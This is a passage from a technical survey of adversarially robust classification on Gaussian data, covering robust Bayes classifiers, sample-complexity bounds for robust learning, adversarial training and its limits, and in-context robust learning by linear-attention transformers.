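Without the ε, this would be the ordinary nearest-mean rule. The robust Bayes classifier soft-thresholds the class mean in advance, as if the adversary always used the full budget. The likelihood-ratio rule instead thresholds the difference between the observed point and each mean, so it can adapt to a weaker attack. It also extends directly to any number of classes.

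Puranik and colleagues compared the two rules for two equally likely classes, where the optimum is known. They prove that the worst attack on the likelihood-ratio rule moves every feature by ε against the sign of μ, whether or not the adversary knows the noise in the point. They also show that the rule's error approaches the optimum as the number of features grows. In simulations, the likelihood-ratio rule was competitive under the worst attack and did better than the other rule under weaker attacks.

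These results depend on how the budget compares with the noise. If the noise is much smaller than ε, a fully attacked feature with |μᵢ| < ε lies within ε of both means and contributes nothing, just as in the robust Bayes classifier. If the noise is much larger than ε, thresholding the observed differences changes little, and the likelihood-ratio rule is almost the same as choosing the nearest mean. The example with one strong and 10,000 weak features falls in this second case. At ε = 0.05, a normal approximation gives the rule a robust error of about 23%, close to the standard Bayes classifier's 23.4% and far above the optimal 2.6%. Adding more such weak features would push the rule's error towards 50%, so it cannot converge to the optimum for every way of spreading the signal across features.

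### Allowing a small fraction of perturbations to succeed

Probabilistically robust learning requires a classifier to be right for all but a fraction ρ of perturbations, drawn for instance uniformly from the budget ball. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* treats this requirement, which is weaker than robustness to every perturbation, as a way to balance average and worst-case performance, and tests it on CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST.

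For linear classifiers on Gaussian data, the relaxation amounts to a smaller perturbation budget. A random perturbation from an ℓ2 ball of radius ε in d dimensions is almost perpendicular to the weights when d is large, and its component along them has a standard deviation of ε/√(d + 2). With d = 1,000 and ρ = 1%, the classifier only has to withstand a shift of about 0.073ε along the weights. If Σ = I, ‖μ‖₂ = 2 and ε = 1, the lowest robust error is 15.9%. Under the relaxed requirement, the standard Bayes classifier has an error of 2.7%, close to its 2.3% error on unperturbed data.

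The effect on an ℓ∞ budget is larger. When many features have similar weights, the random pushes on them mostly cancel. For ρ = 1% the total push is then about 1.34ε‖w‖₂ instead of ε‖w‖₁, the same as under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 1.34ε. The ℓ1 penalty removed weak features, and without it the relaxed problem no longer favors discarding them. With one strong feature, 10,000 weak ones and ε = 0.05, the standard Bayes classifier has a relaxed error rate of about 5 in 100 million, but an adversary who chooses the perturbation can make it misclassify 23.4% of points.

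## How many samples it takes to learn the robust classifier

The formulas for the robust Bayes classifier use the true μ and Σ. A learner has only n labelled, unperturbed samples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_n, y_n) and must estimate both. Dan and colleagues measure the effect of this estimation by the excess risk, which is the robust error of the learned classifier minus that of the robust Bayes classifier. They show that if the learner uses the obvious method of putting the estimates into the quadratic programme, the excess risk falls in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of features.

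### Putting estimates into the programme

Multiplying each point by its label merges the two classes into a single Gaussian, N(μ, Σ). The method estimates its mean and covariance in the usual way:

μ̂ = (y₁x₁ + … + y_nx_n)/n, Σ̂ = (x₁x₁ᵀ + … + x_nx_nᵀ)/n − μ̂μ̂ᵀ.

It then solves the quadratic programme as if these were the true values. The solution ẑ is the estimated worst shift, and the learned weights are

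ŵ = Σ̂⁻¹(μ̂ − ẑ).

This is a plug-in estimator. It works for every attack norm and does not require knowing the AdvSNR, written r in this section. It does require more samples than features, because otherwise Σ̂ has no inverse.

The main theorem of Dan and colleagues is that the excess risk is at most of order

e^(−r²/8) · r · d/n,

with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows. They assume only that r stays above some positive constant, since at r = 0 every classifier has a robust error of at least 1/2.

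The abstract on the proceedings website for Dan and colleagues' paper has e^(−r²/2), while the preprint and the full conference paper have e^(−r²/8). The full paper defines r as 2a, where a is the Σ⁻¹-length of the effective mean, and the exponent −r²/8 matches that definition. The abstract would be correct if r stood for a instead, because (2a)²/8 = a²/2.

### Why the excess falls like 1/n

The estimates μ̂ and Σ̂ have errors of order √(d/n), but the excess is smaller, of order d/n, because the robust Bayes classifier has the largest robust margin that any weights can reach, r/2. Near a smooth maximum, a small change in the weights lowers the margin by an amount proportional to the square of the change.

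Let δ = r/2 − m(ŵ) be the amount by which the learned classifier's margin falls short of the optimal margin. For small δ, the excess risk is about φ(r/2)·δ, where φ(t) = e^(−t²/2)/√(2π) is the standard normal density. The factor e^(−r²/8) in the theorem comes from φ(r/2).

Under an ℓ∞ attack the hilltop isn't smooth, because the penalty ε‖w‖₁ has kinks. A feature with |μᵢ| < ε should have zero weight, and giving it a small weight t costs an amount proportional to t, not t². Dan and colleagues get round this with an exact identity. Writing ‖w‖_Σ for √(wᵀΣw), they show that ‖ŵ‖_Σ · δ is the sum of four terms:

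- −½(‖w*‖_Σ − ‖ŵ‖_Σ)²,
- w*·(ẑ − z*),
- −½‖ẑ − z*‖²_Σ⁻¹,
- ½‖(Σ − Σ̂)ŵ + (μ̂ − μ)‖²_Σ⁻¹.

The two terms with a minus sign cannot be positive. Neither can w*·(ẑ − z*), because no vector within the budget has a larger product with w* than z* does. That leaves

δ ≤ ‖(Σ − Σ̂)ŵ + (μ̂ − μ)‖²_Σ⁻¹ / (2‖ŵ‖_Σ),

in which the estimation errors appear only as a square. The kinks do no harm because the plug-in estimator makes the same kind of cut as the optimal classifier, setting weak features to exactly zero.

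We can read off approximate constants when n is much larger than d. The squared error of the mean, ‖μ̂ − μ‖²_Σ⁻¹, averages d/n. The squared error from the covariance averages about (d/n)·r²/4, and ‖ŵ‖_Σ is close to r/2. The bound on the excess risk is then roughly

φ(r/2) · (d/(nr)) · (1 + r²/4).

In the last factor, the 1 comes from estimating the mean and the r²/4 from estimating the covariance. At r = 6, not knowing Σ makes the bound ten times as large. For the running example under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.5, where r = 3 and d = 2, the bound with 100 samples is about 0.3 percentage points, on top of the unavoidable 6.7%.

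If the learner knows Σ, only the 1 remains, and the rate improves from e^(−r²/8)·r·d/n to e^(−r²/8)·d/(rn). Dan and colleagues prove this separately.

### The lower bound

No learning method can do much better in the worst case. Dan and colleagues show that, for any method, some μ and Σ with AdvSNR r give an excess risk of at least the order of

e^(−(1/8 + o(1))r²) · d/n,

where o(1) stands for a quantity that goes to zero as r grows. It absorbs factors like r and 1/r, which is why the upper and lower bounds count as matching. The rate d/n, up to these factors, is the minimax rate.

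The proof uses a lower bound for standard classification by Li and colleagues. For any standard problem with mean μ′, covariance Σ and signal-to-noise ratio r, let z be the vector within the attack budget that maximizes μ′ᵀΣ⁻¹z, and let μ = μ′ + z. The worst shift of μ leads back to μ′, so the robust problem for μ has AdvSNR r. Any classifier's robust error on μ is at least its standard error on μ′, and the lowest possible errors of the two problems are equal. The classifier's excess error is therefore at least as large in the robust problem as in the standard one.

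The printed proof then applies this inequality to learned classifiers, which skips a step. The training data have mean μ in the robust problem but the shorter mean μ′ in the standard one, and the direction of a longer mean is easier to estimate. For example, suppose the learner knows that Σ = I, and the attack is ℓ2 with ‖μ‖₂ = 3 and ε = 1. The effective mean then has length 2. The classifier sign(μ̂·x) has an excess of about φ(2)(d − 1)/(6n) in the robust problem. In a standard problem with a mean of length 2, the excess would be about φ(2)(d − 1)/(4n), which is 50% larger.

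The theorem still holds because the worst case ranges over all covariances. If Σ = σ²I with a very large σ, the budget is negligible next to the noise, and the robust problem is practically the standard problem with the same r, so the lower bound for standard classification carries over. Because this argument relies on cases where the adversary hardly matters, it doesn't show that learning is this hard for a given covariance and budget.

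### What an attack costs the learner

At equal signal-to-noise ratio, robust learning is no harder than standard learning, apart from constants and lower-order factors. Learning gets slower under attack because the attack lowers the ratio. In the example with Σ = I, ‖μ‖₂ = 3 and ε = 1, the ratio r falls from 6 to 4, so the factor e^(−r²/8) increases about 12-fold, from 0.011 to 0.135.

This example is simple enough to check without the asymptotic formula. The standard and the robust Bayes classifier are both sign(μ·x), so a learner who knows that Σ = I uses sign(μ̂·x) in either case. When d is large, its standard error is close to

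Φ̄( ‖μ‖₂² / √(‖μ‖₂² + d/n) ),

and an ℓ2 attack subtracts ε inside the brackets. With 1,000 features this gives:

| Samples | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.4% | 55.5% |
| 50 | 4.7% | 25.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.22% | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.14% | 2.4% |
| Unlimited | 0.13% | 2.3% |

At 10,000 samples, the excess error is 0.0075 percentage points without an attack and 0.091 with one, which matches the predicted factor of 12. Reaching the same excess in percentage points takes 12 times as many samples under attack. But the attack also makes the lowest possible error 17 times as high, so the excess falls from 5.6% of that minimum to 4.0%. Getting within 5% of the lowest possible error therefore takes fewer samples with the attack than without it.

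For a general covariance and attack norm, the ratio of the two exponential factors is

exp( ½(‖μ‖²_Σ⁻¹ − ‖μ − z*‖²_Σ⁻¹) ).

(The preprint's informal version of this formula has the difference the wrong way round, which would make robust learning faster. The calculation in its appendix ends with the right sign.) With Σ = I and an ℓ2 attack, the ratio becomes exp(ε‖μ‖₂ − ε²/2), and Dan and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

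- If ε is at most of order 1/‖μ‖₂, the attack slows learning by no more than a constant factor. For ‖μ‖₂ = 3 and ε = 1/3, the factor is 2.6.
- If ‖μ‖₂ is at least of order log d and ε at least of order (log d)/‖μ‖₂, the factor can grow like a power of d. With ‖μ‖₂ = 7 and ε = 1 it is already 665.
- If ‖μ‖₂ is at least of order √d and ε at least of order d/‖μ‖₂, the factor can grow exponentially in d.

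In the exponential case, with d = 1,000 and ‖μ‖₂ = √d, the standard Bayes error is about 10⁻²¹⁹. The factor is huge mostly because the standard problem is so easy, and no test set could be large enough to detect an excess error that small.

### A classifier that stops improving

Schmidt and colleagues used a simpler learner, the averaging classifier sign(μ̂·x), even for ℓ∞ attacks. With unlimited data it becomes sign(μ·x), which is the standard Bayes classifier for spherical data. An ℓ∞ adversary can exploit this classifier, so the learner's excess risk generally converges to a positive value.

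Dan and colleagues demonstrate this in their simulation with 50 features, in which an ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 0.1 can exactly cancel every feature but the first. They train both classifiers on between 50 and 12,800 samples, doubling the number each time, and average the results over ten repetitions. The plug-in estimator's excess keeps falling towards zero, while the averaging classifier's levels off. The formula for linear classifiers puts that level at 6.4, 4.1 and 0.6 percentage points when the first feature's mean is 0.6, 1.1 and 2.1, respectively.

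In the conference version, the simulation starts at 100 samples. With 50 samples and 50 features, Σ̂ has no inverse, so the plug-in estimator isn't defined.

### One sample for accuracy, many for robustness

A plateau of a few percentage points doesn't matter if the goal is just to get the error below a fixed level. Schmidt and colleagues asked how many samples this takes. They set Σ = σ²I, with a mean of length √d and a noise level σ of at most a constant times d^(1/4), and proved three results:

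- One sample is enough for a standard error of at most 1%, with high probability. The classifier simply uses the weights w = y₁x₁.
- Under an ℓ∞ attack, the averaging classifier has a robust error of at most 1%, with high probability, once n is at least a constant times ε²√d. This holds for ε between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼. For smaller budgets, one sample is again enough.
- If μ is itself random, with distribution N(0, I), and σ equals a constant times d^(1/4), then no learning algorithm has an expected robust error below ½(1 − 1/d) unless n exceeds a constant times ε²√d/log d.

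If the attack budget stays fixed as the dimension d grows, robust learning takes about √d times as many samples as standard learning, up to a logarithmic factor.

Later papers state this lower bound more loosely. The conference slides for *Optimal Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) state that a learner needs about √d samples for every σ up to d^(1/4)/32. The bound is for σ of exactly that order, and with less noise a learner can need far fewer samples. The bound also concerns an average over random means and shrinks with ε².

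The gap comes from noise in the weights. With one sample, each weight is the feature's true mean plus noise of size σ, which is much larger than the mean. When the classifier scores a new point, the noise in the d weights largely cancels, so the standard classification error is low. An adversary, however, can move each feature against the sign of its weight, which shifts the score toward the wrong class by ε|wᵢ| whether the weight reflects signal or noise. These shifts add up across features. Averaging n samples reduces the noise to σ/√n, and the attack stops succeeding only when ε times this noise level is small compared with the typical mean.

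The √d describes how the number of samples needed grows with the number of features d, and the constants are small. With 10,000 features, σ = 5, means of typical size 1 and ε = 0.25, the averaging classifier has a standard error of 0.004% after one sample and a robust error of about 53%. Two samples reduce the robust error to 7%, and three reduce it to 0.5%. With 100 million features and σ = 50, one sample still gives a standard error of 0.003%, but reaching a robust error of 1% takes 117 samples.

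The lower bound again uses an adversary who shifts every point in a class by the same vector. Given the samples, the learner's posterior distribution for μ is Gaussian with some mean μ̃. If every coordinate of μ̃ is at most ε in absolute value, the adversary can subtract μ̃ from the positive points and add it to the negative ones. The two classes then have the same distribution given what the learner knows, so one perturbation per class defeats every learning algorithm trained on those samples. Schmidt and colleagues connect this to the observation that adversarial examples made for one neural network often fool others.

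### The exact average error

Schmidt and colleagues left a logarithmic gap between their upper and lower bounds. Bhagoji and colleagues closed it by computing the lowest possible average error exactly. They measure everything in units of the noise, so Σ = I, and draw μ from N(0, I/m). In the earlier notation, m is σ² and their budget is β = ε/σ. (This is why they quote the sample size of Schmidt and colleagues as about β²d. With σ² proportional to √d, β²d is proportional to ε²√d.)

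After n samples, Bayes' rule gives μ a Gaussian distribution with mean

μ̃ = (y₁x₁ + … + y_nx_n)/(m + n)

and covariance I/(m + n). A new point, multiplied by its label, then has the distribution N(μ̃, (1 + 1/(m + n))I). For the learner, this is the original problem again, two Gaussian classes with known means ±μ̃ and a known covariance. The best learning rule is the robust Bayes classifier for these classes. Under an ℓ∞ attack, it averages the labelled samples, shrinks the average by the factor n/(m + n), and soft-thresholds the result by β.

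The lowest average error is the robust error of this rule, averaged over training samples. Bhagoji and colleagues express it as the probability that a standard normal vector V is the sum of a vector of length at most ρt and a perturbation within the budget ρβ, where t is another standard normal variable and ρ² = m(m + n)/n. Their formula omits the condition t ≥ 0, without which it gives twice the true error. Their proof also treats the new point's covariance as I, leaving out the term 1/(m + n). Including this term changes ρt to t√(m(m + n + 1)/n), a negligible difference when m is large.

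The bound of Schmidt and colleagues counts only those training samples after which the adversary can cancel μ̃ completely. The exact formula also counts cases where it can cancel most of it. For 100 million features, σ = 50 and ε = 0.25, the difference is considerable:

| Samples | Lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues | Lowest possible average error | Averaging classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48% | 50% | 100% |
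| 20 | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| 37 | 0% | 1.0% | 100% |
| 117 | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |

The averaging classifier needs three times as many samples as the best rule, which removes most of the noise in the weights by soft-thresholding. With too few samples, the averaging classifier is far worse than always giving the same answer. Even the best rule needs 37 samples for robust accuracy, where one was enough for standard accuracy, so the gap between robust and standard learning is not due to a poor learner.

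### Why falling signal-to-noise does not explain the gap

The AdvSNR, which the slides by Dan and colleagues present as the reason robust classification requires more data, does explain this requirement for the excess risk with many samples. But it cannot explain the √d gap of Schmidt and colleagues.

In the example with 100 million features, the attack lowers the signal-to-noise ratio from about 400 to 325. At r = 325, the factor e^(−r²/8) is about e^(−13,000), so the rate predicts a negligible excess error from the first sample on. Yet every learner still has a robust error of about 50% after four samples. The rate fails here because its derivation assumes that the learned weights are close to optimal, which requires n to be much larger than d. Schmidt and colleagues study sample sizes near √d, where the weights are mostly noise.

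The three results also measure error differently. Dan and colleagues take the worst μ and Σ for a given r and study how quickly the remaining excess error approaches zero. Bhagoji and colleagues average over random means and give the total error at every n, but their learner must know m and the spherical covariance. Schmidt and colleagues study how many samples it takes to bring the error below 1%, regardless of whether it ever reaches the optimum. The first result is more useful when there are many samples per feature, and the other two when there are far more features than samples.

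### Sparse means under an ℓ∞ attack

The worst case that Dan and colleagues consider includes means whose signal is spread over all d features. When the signal is concentrated in a few features, an ℓ∞ budget can make learning easier, as the thresholding formula shows.

Suppose Σ = I, the learner knows this, and k features have means above ε in absolute value. If no feature lies within a few multiples of 1/√n of the threshold, the plug-in estimator drops the other d − k features just as the robust Bayes classifier does. Their estimation errors then have no effect, and the excess risk is about

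φ(r/2) · (k − 1)/(nr),

with k in place of d. A feature whose mean is exactly ε gets a nonzero weight about half the time and contributes about half as much as a used one. All 49 weak features in the simulation of Dan and colleagues are of this kind.

For features with a mean of zero, the largest of d sampling errors is about √(2 log d/n), so thresholding by ε removes all of them once n exceeds about 2 log d/ε². The attack budget ε thus serves the same purpose as the penalty in sparse discriminant analysis, but it needs no tuning.

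Suppose one feature has mean 2, another 10,000 have mean 0, ε = 0.1, and there are 2,000 samples. Although there are five times as many features as samples, soft-thresholding μ̂ by 0.1 usually removes every useless feature. The resulting classifier has a robust error of about 2.9% and a standard error of 2.3%, both nearly optimal. The averaging classifier keeps 10,000 small random weights, which raise its standard error to 9.1% and its robust error to nearly 100%. Soft-thresholding therefore improves accuracy here even without an attack.

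This depends on knowing Σ. If the learner has to estimate a general covariance matrix, the plug-in estimator again needs more samples than features.

### Unlabelled data

Dan and colleagues credit three 2019 papers with showing that, given unlabelled samples, a learner can reach high robust accuracy with only as many labelled samples as standard learning takes.

In the example with 100 million features, one labelled sample gives a classifier with a standard error of 0.003%. This classifier is useless under attack, but it can label the training data because they are unperturbed. It will almost certainly label 120 unlabelled points without a mistake. Averaging these points with their new labels gives a classifier with a robust error below 1%, with only one label provided. The method relies on standard learning being much easier than robust learning, because if the first classifier made many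 mistakes, they would carry over into the average.

### Data that are nearly binary

The √d gap also depends on the data being Gaussian. Schmidt and colleagues compare the Gaussian model with a second model in which every feature is +1 or −1. The two classes have opposite sign patterns, and each feature of a data point matches its class's pattern with probability slightly above 1/2.

One sample is again enough for a standard error of 1%, and linear classifiers again need many more samples to be robust. But a nonlinear classifier can first round every feature to +1 or −1. No ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1 changes the rounded values, so a single sample also gives a robust error of at most 1%. In the Gaussian model, nonlinear classifiers also need more samples to be robust, because the lower bound holds for every learning algorithm.

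Schmidt and colleagues see the same contrast in images. The pixels of the handwritten digits in MNIST are nearly black or white, and adding a thresholding layer to a network substantially reduced the number of training images it needed for robustness. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, thresholding made no significant difference. A CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ attacks classified attacked training images almost perfectly, but its accuracy on attacked test images was 47%, compared with about 87% on unperturbed ones. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, standard accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller sample size than robust accuracy.

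These experiments agree qualitatively with the theory, but they don't test it. Nobody knows the best possible robust error on photographs, so part of the shortfall could come from the network or the training method rather than a lack of data.

### As many features as samples

When d is comparable to n or larger, estimating Σ becomes hopeless without further assumptions, and even knowing it may not help. Minsker, Ndaoud and Shen (2025), in *Classification in the high dimensional Anisotropic mixture framework*, study this case without a test-time adversary. They require the squared length of μ to be at least Δ² times the largest eigenvalue of Σ, and find that the worst-case error of the best method behaves like

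exp( −c Δ⁴/(Δ² + D/n) ),

where c is a constant that differs between their upper and lower bounds. D is an effective number of dimensions, the sum of the squared eigenvalues of Σ divided by the square of the largest. It equals d for spherical data and can be much smaller if a few directions dominate. Accurate classification is possible only if Δ² is large compared with both 1 and √(D/n).

The averaging classifier achieves this rate, but linear discriminant analysis, with weights Σ⁻¹μ̂, does not, even when it uses the true Σ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ magnifies the sampling errors in every direction with a small variance, and when d ≥ n there are too many such directions. With far fewer features than samples, discriminant analysis is the better method whenever accurate classification is possible.

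The robust plug-in estimator also multiplies by an inverse covariance, so it can suffer in the same way. Suppose μ has length 3 and lies in a direction with variance 1, while 10,000 other directions have variance 0.01 and carry no signal. There are 100 samples, the learner knows Σ, and the attack is ℓ2 with ε = 1:

| Classifier | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.14% | 2.6% |
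| Discriminant analysis with the true Σ | 19% | 100% |
| Robust plug-in with the true Σ | 0.18% | 41% |
| Robust Bayes | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The plug-in estimator adds a ridge parameter to Σ, which almost completely fixes the standard classification error but does not fix the robust error. The sampling errors in the 10,000 directions that carry no signal add up to a vector of length 1, which enters the optimization as if it were signal. The resulting classifier is therefore designed for an adversary that uses most of its budget in those directions, and it protects the one useful direction too little. The ridge parameter would be 0.5 with the true μ, but it is 0.14 with the estimate.

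Averaging doesn't always work well, because with unlimited data its weights become μ, which was a poor choice in the running example. Minsker and colleagues find that a third option, the shortest weight vector that fits every training label exactly, sometimes beats both. In a simulation with 500 features and 30 samples, it did best when three directions had a variance of 1 and all others 0.01, and about as well as averaging when the variances were spread evenly between 0 and 1. They also prove that it can withstand an adversary who adds noise to some features of the training data, but this adversary does not change the test points.

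## Whether adversarial training finds the optimal classifier

The plug-in estimator assumes that the classes are Gaussian. With real data, most people instead use adversarial training, which minimises a loss on training points that an adversary has perturbed as harmfully as the budget allows. On Gaussian data, it also leads to the robust Bayes classifier if samples are unlimited, but with only a few samples per feature, it can do much worse than simple averaging.

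### A loss on attacked points

Counting errors gives a training algorithm little to work with, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the count as it is. Adversarial training replaces the count with a surrogate loss ℓ(t), a decreasing function of the score t = y(w·x). Common choices are the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−t)), the exponential loss e^(−t) and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − t), all of them convex. For a linear classifier without an intercept, training minimises the average over the samples of

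max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ( yᵢ w·(xᵢ + δ) ).

For a neural network, one has to search for the worst δ. For a linear classifier, it is the perturbation that lowers the score most, by ε‖w‖*. As *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* points out, training then amounts to minimising the average of

ℓ( yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖* ),

which is a convex function of w if ℓ is convex and decreasing.

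### With unlimited data, the direction is right

With unlimited data, the average becomes an expectation. In the Gaussian model, the attacked score has mean w·μ − ε‖w‖* and standard deviation s = √(wᵀΣw). The mean equals s·m(w), where m(w) is the robust margin.

For a fixed spread s, a direction of w with a larger robust margin moves the whole distribution of scores upwards, which lowers the average of any decreasing loss. So for every s, the best direction is the one with the largest robust margin, which is the direction of the robust Bayes classifier. The choice of loss affects only s, the length of the weights, which has no effect on the predictions. This argument works for every attack norm.

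Convexity matters for the existence of a minimum. If ε < ‖μ‖ and the loss slopes downwards at zero, lengthening the weights from zero helps at first. A convex loss eventually punishes long weights, because some attacked scores are negative and lengthening makes them more so. The exponential loss shows the link with the earlier theory most directly. Its expected value under attack is

exp( ½wᵀΣw − μ·w + ε‖w‖* ),

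and the exponent is exactly the objective of the dual problem.

Kumano proves the ℓ2 case by setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero. Gaussian integration by parts turns this condition into

(cΣ + (ε/‖w‖₂) I) w = μ,

where c is a positive number that depends on the loss. Dividing by c gives a multiple of (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ with the correct τ.

The training budget has to match the budget at test time, since training with another budget finds the best classifier for that one.

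If one class is more common, the classifier needs an intercept. Adversarial training still finds the right direction, but whether it finds the right threshold depends on the loss. It does with the logistic and exponential losses, because the function that minimises them on the shifted classes is linear. With the hinge loss, the threshold can be wrong. In the earlier example with ‖μ‖₂ = 1, a positive share of 20% and ε = 0.5, the linear rule with the lowest hinge loss always predicts −1, which gives a robust error of 20%, compared with the optimum of 18.6%.

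### Surrogate losses for other classifiers

The shift argument extends the result to nonlinear classifiers. Let f be any function of x, with sign(f(x)) as the prediction. An adversary who applies the worst shift z* to each class stays within the budget, so the expected loss under attack is at least the expected loss on the shifted classes. For equally likely classes, the logarithm of the ratio of the shifted densities, 2w*·x, minimises the logistic loss on the shifted classes. No allowed perturbation increases this function's loss more than z* does, so it also minimises the loss under attack. A neural network that reached the lowest possible adversarial logistic loss on the whole distribution would therefore have the lowest robust error.

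Outside such models, minimizing a convex surrogate may not minimize the robust error. A surrogate is calibrated if minimizing its average also minimizes the robust error. Dobriban and colleagues cite earlier results that convex surrogates are in general not calibrated for robust error.

Once ε reaches ‖μ‖ in the Gaussian model, a function can have nearly the minimum expected loss under attack and still have a robust error far from optimal. The adversary can make the classes identical, so no function has an expected convex loss below ℓ(0). Let f alternate between +a and −a in a pattern so fine that every ball of radius ε contains both values. Its loss under attack is ℓ(−a) at every point, which approaches ℓ(0) as a shrinks. But the adversary can change every prediction, so the robust error of f is 100%, while a classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 50%.

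A linear classifier cannot alternate like this, and Dobriban and colleagues show that for linear classifiers, minimizing a convex surrogate also minimizes the robust error in many settings. Their result requires more than convexity. In the Gaussian model with equal classes, a decreasing loss with a minimum at nonzero weights is enough, because all attacked scores have the same bell shape.

### A few samples per feature

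With limited data, the outcome of adversarial training depends on the number of samples per feature, n/d. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* gives the exact limits of the standard and robust accuracy when n and d grow together at a fixed ratio. The behaviour changes at a threshold value of this ratio. The training data are robustly separable only below this threshold, meaning that some linear classifier classifies every training point correctly under every allowed perturbation.

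If a linear classifier separates the training data even under attack, scaling up its weights pushes the training loss towards zero, so the loss alone doesn't determine their direction. The usual choice is the classifier with the largest margin, meaning the one whose lowest score under attack is highest for a given weight length. Gradient descent on the logistic loss also approaches this classifier.

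For example, take Σ = I, ‖μ‖₂ = 3 and an ℓ2 budget of 1, where the lowest robust error is 2.3%. The threshold is then at about 14 samples per feature. Below it, the limiting robust errors for large d are:

| Samples per feature | Largest margin | Averaging classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 5.1% | 2.4% |

The largest-margin classifier depends mainly on the few training points closest to the boundary, while averaging uses every training point. Averaging also benefits here from the spherical covariance.

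Under an ℓ2 attack, the adversary lowers every score by ε times the length of the weight vector. This reduces every classifier's margin by the same amount, so the same classifier still has the largest margin. The first column would therefore be the same for training without an adversary. *Precise Statistical Analysis* similarly finds that in the separable case, ℓ2 training does not affect standard accuracy, while ℓ1 and ℓ∞ training lower it.

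Well above the threshold, we can calculate how many more samples adversarial training needs than averaging to reach the same excess risk. For spherical data under ℓ2 attack, the factor is

E[ℓ′(t)²] / (E[ℓ′(t)])²,

where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss and t is the attacked score. The factor is 1 only if the slope is constant. Otherwise, points with high scores lie where the loss is almost flat and contribute little. In the example, the factor is about 15 for the logistic loss, 17 for the hinge loss and 55 for the exponential loss.

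A larger training budget lowers the scores and makes the slopes more even. With the logistic loss, the factor is about 240 without an adversary, 15 with a budget of 1 and 2.2 with a budget of 2. Adversarial training therefore also improves accuracy on unperturbed points, as *Precise Statistical Analysis* reports for ℓ2 training in the non-separable case. With ℓ∞ training, this accuracy improves at first as the budget grows, then declines because training starts to remove useful features.

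*Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis, 2020) derives similar limits for training with a ridge penalty. The resulting robust error has the same form as the formula for linear classifiers. It depends on the strength of the learned weights along the standard Bayes direction, the size of the remaining noise, and the drop in score that the attack causes. A minimax problem in eight scalar variables determines these three quantities.

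In simulations of ℓ∞ training with the hinge loss, on spherical data with 200 features, errors averaged over 20 runs closely matched the theory. The standard and robust errors both fell as the number of samples per feature grew, with a sharp drop just after the data stopped being robustly separable, and the robust error approached the optimum. For ℓ2 attacks with ‖μ‖₂ = 1, Taheri and colleagues prove that the error reaches the optimum in the limit of unlimited samples per feature for any training budget between 0 and 1. The training budget need not match the attack budget here because the data are spherical.

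### When more data widens the gap

More data should bring adversarial training closer to the robust Bayes classifier, but not necessarily closer to ordinary training. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, study the difference between the two methods' average losses on unperturbed test points. They consider an ℓ∞ attack on independent features and use the linear loss −y(w·x). This loss has no minimum, so they limit every weight to between −W and W.

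Their two classifiers are then easy to write down. Standard training gives every feature the weight W or −W, according to the sign of its estimated mean. Robust training does the same if the estimated mean exceeds ε in absolute value, and otherwise sets the weight to zero. The size of the gap depends on the budget:

- If ε is smaller than every nonzero mean, the gap first widens with more data and later shrinks to zero.
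- If ε is larger than every mean, the gap widens with every additional sample and approaches a positive limit.

With a single feature of mean 1 and standard deviation 2, W = 1 and ε = 0.5, the gap is about 0.01 after one sample, peaks at 0.12 after about 14 and drops below 0.01 by 100. With ε = 0.9, the peak comes at about 24 samples. The gap widens at first because the standard classifier benefits as soon as the estimated mean has the right sign, while the robust classifier ignores the feature until the estimate exceeds ε. (Chen and colleagues give limits for the strong attack that are twice too large. Those values would require robust training to reverse a weight instead of setting it to zero.)

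The gap eventually closes because of the limit on the weights. In the running example with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, both methods end up with the weights (W, W), so the gap disappears. But these weights have a robust error of 3.1%, compared with 2.4% for the robust Bayes classifier. The robust Bayes classifier also has a higher standard error than the standard Bayes classifier, and more data cannot remove that difference. Chen and colleagues find similar patterns in a model with binary features and in experiments with linear regression.

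### Attacking once instead of at every step

Adversarial training recomputes the attack whenever the weights change, which makes it hard to analyse for more complicated data. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) study a simpler stand-in, where they fit a classifier to clean data, perturb each training point once against it, and fit a second classifier to the perturbed points. Their Gaussian data contain a core feature that always matches the label and a spurious one that usually does. For ℓ∞ perturbations and moderately biased data, the second classifier often relies less on the spurious feature than the first does, but in other cases it relies on that feature more. They observe the same pattern with ordinary adversarial training.

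In the two-class model, the stand-in works only when the attack budget is small enough. In the running example with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, it moves the means to ±(1.5, 0) and finds the robust Bayes classifier. With a budget of 1, it moves them to ±(1, −0.5), which reverses the sign of the second feature's mean. The resulting classifier has weights (1, −12.5) and misclassifies 94% of unperturbed points. Full adversarial training would set the second feature's weight to zero, because the feature is useless under this attack.

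### Training once for many tasks

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because it requires repeated attacks, so Kumano asks whether a model can be trained this way once and then reused. The model is a simplified transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with linear attention. Its input, or prompt, consists of N clean labelled examples from a task and one query point, which an ℓ2 adversary may have perturbed. The transformer must predict the query's label without changing its parameters, which is called in-context learning.

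Each task is a two-class Gaussian problem. All tasks have the same μ and Σ up to a random rotation U, so the class means are ±Uμ and the covariance is UΣUᵀ. During pretraining, the transformer sees T such tasks and minimises the average loss on their attacked queries. Kumano proves that with enough layers, the pretrained transformer's excess risk on any new task from this family is of order

1/√T + 1/N.

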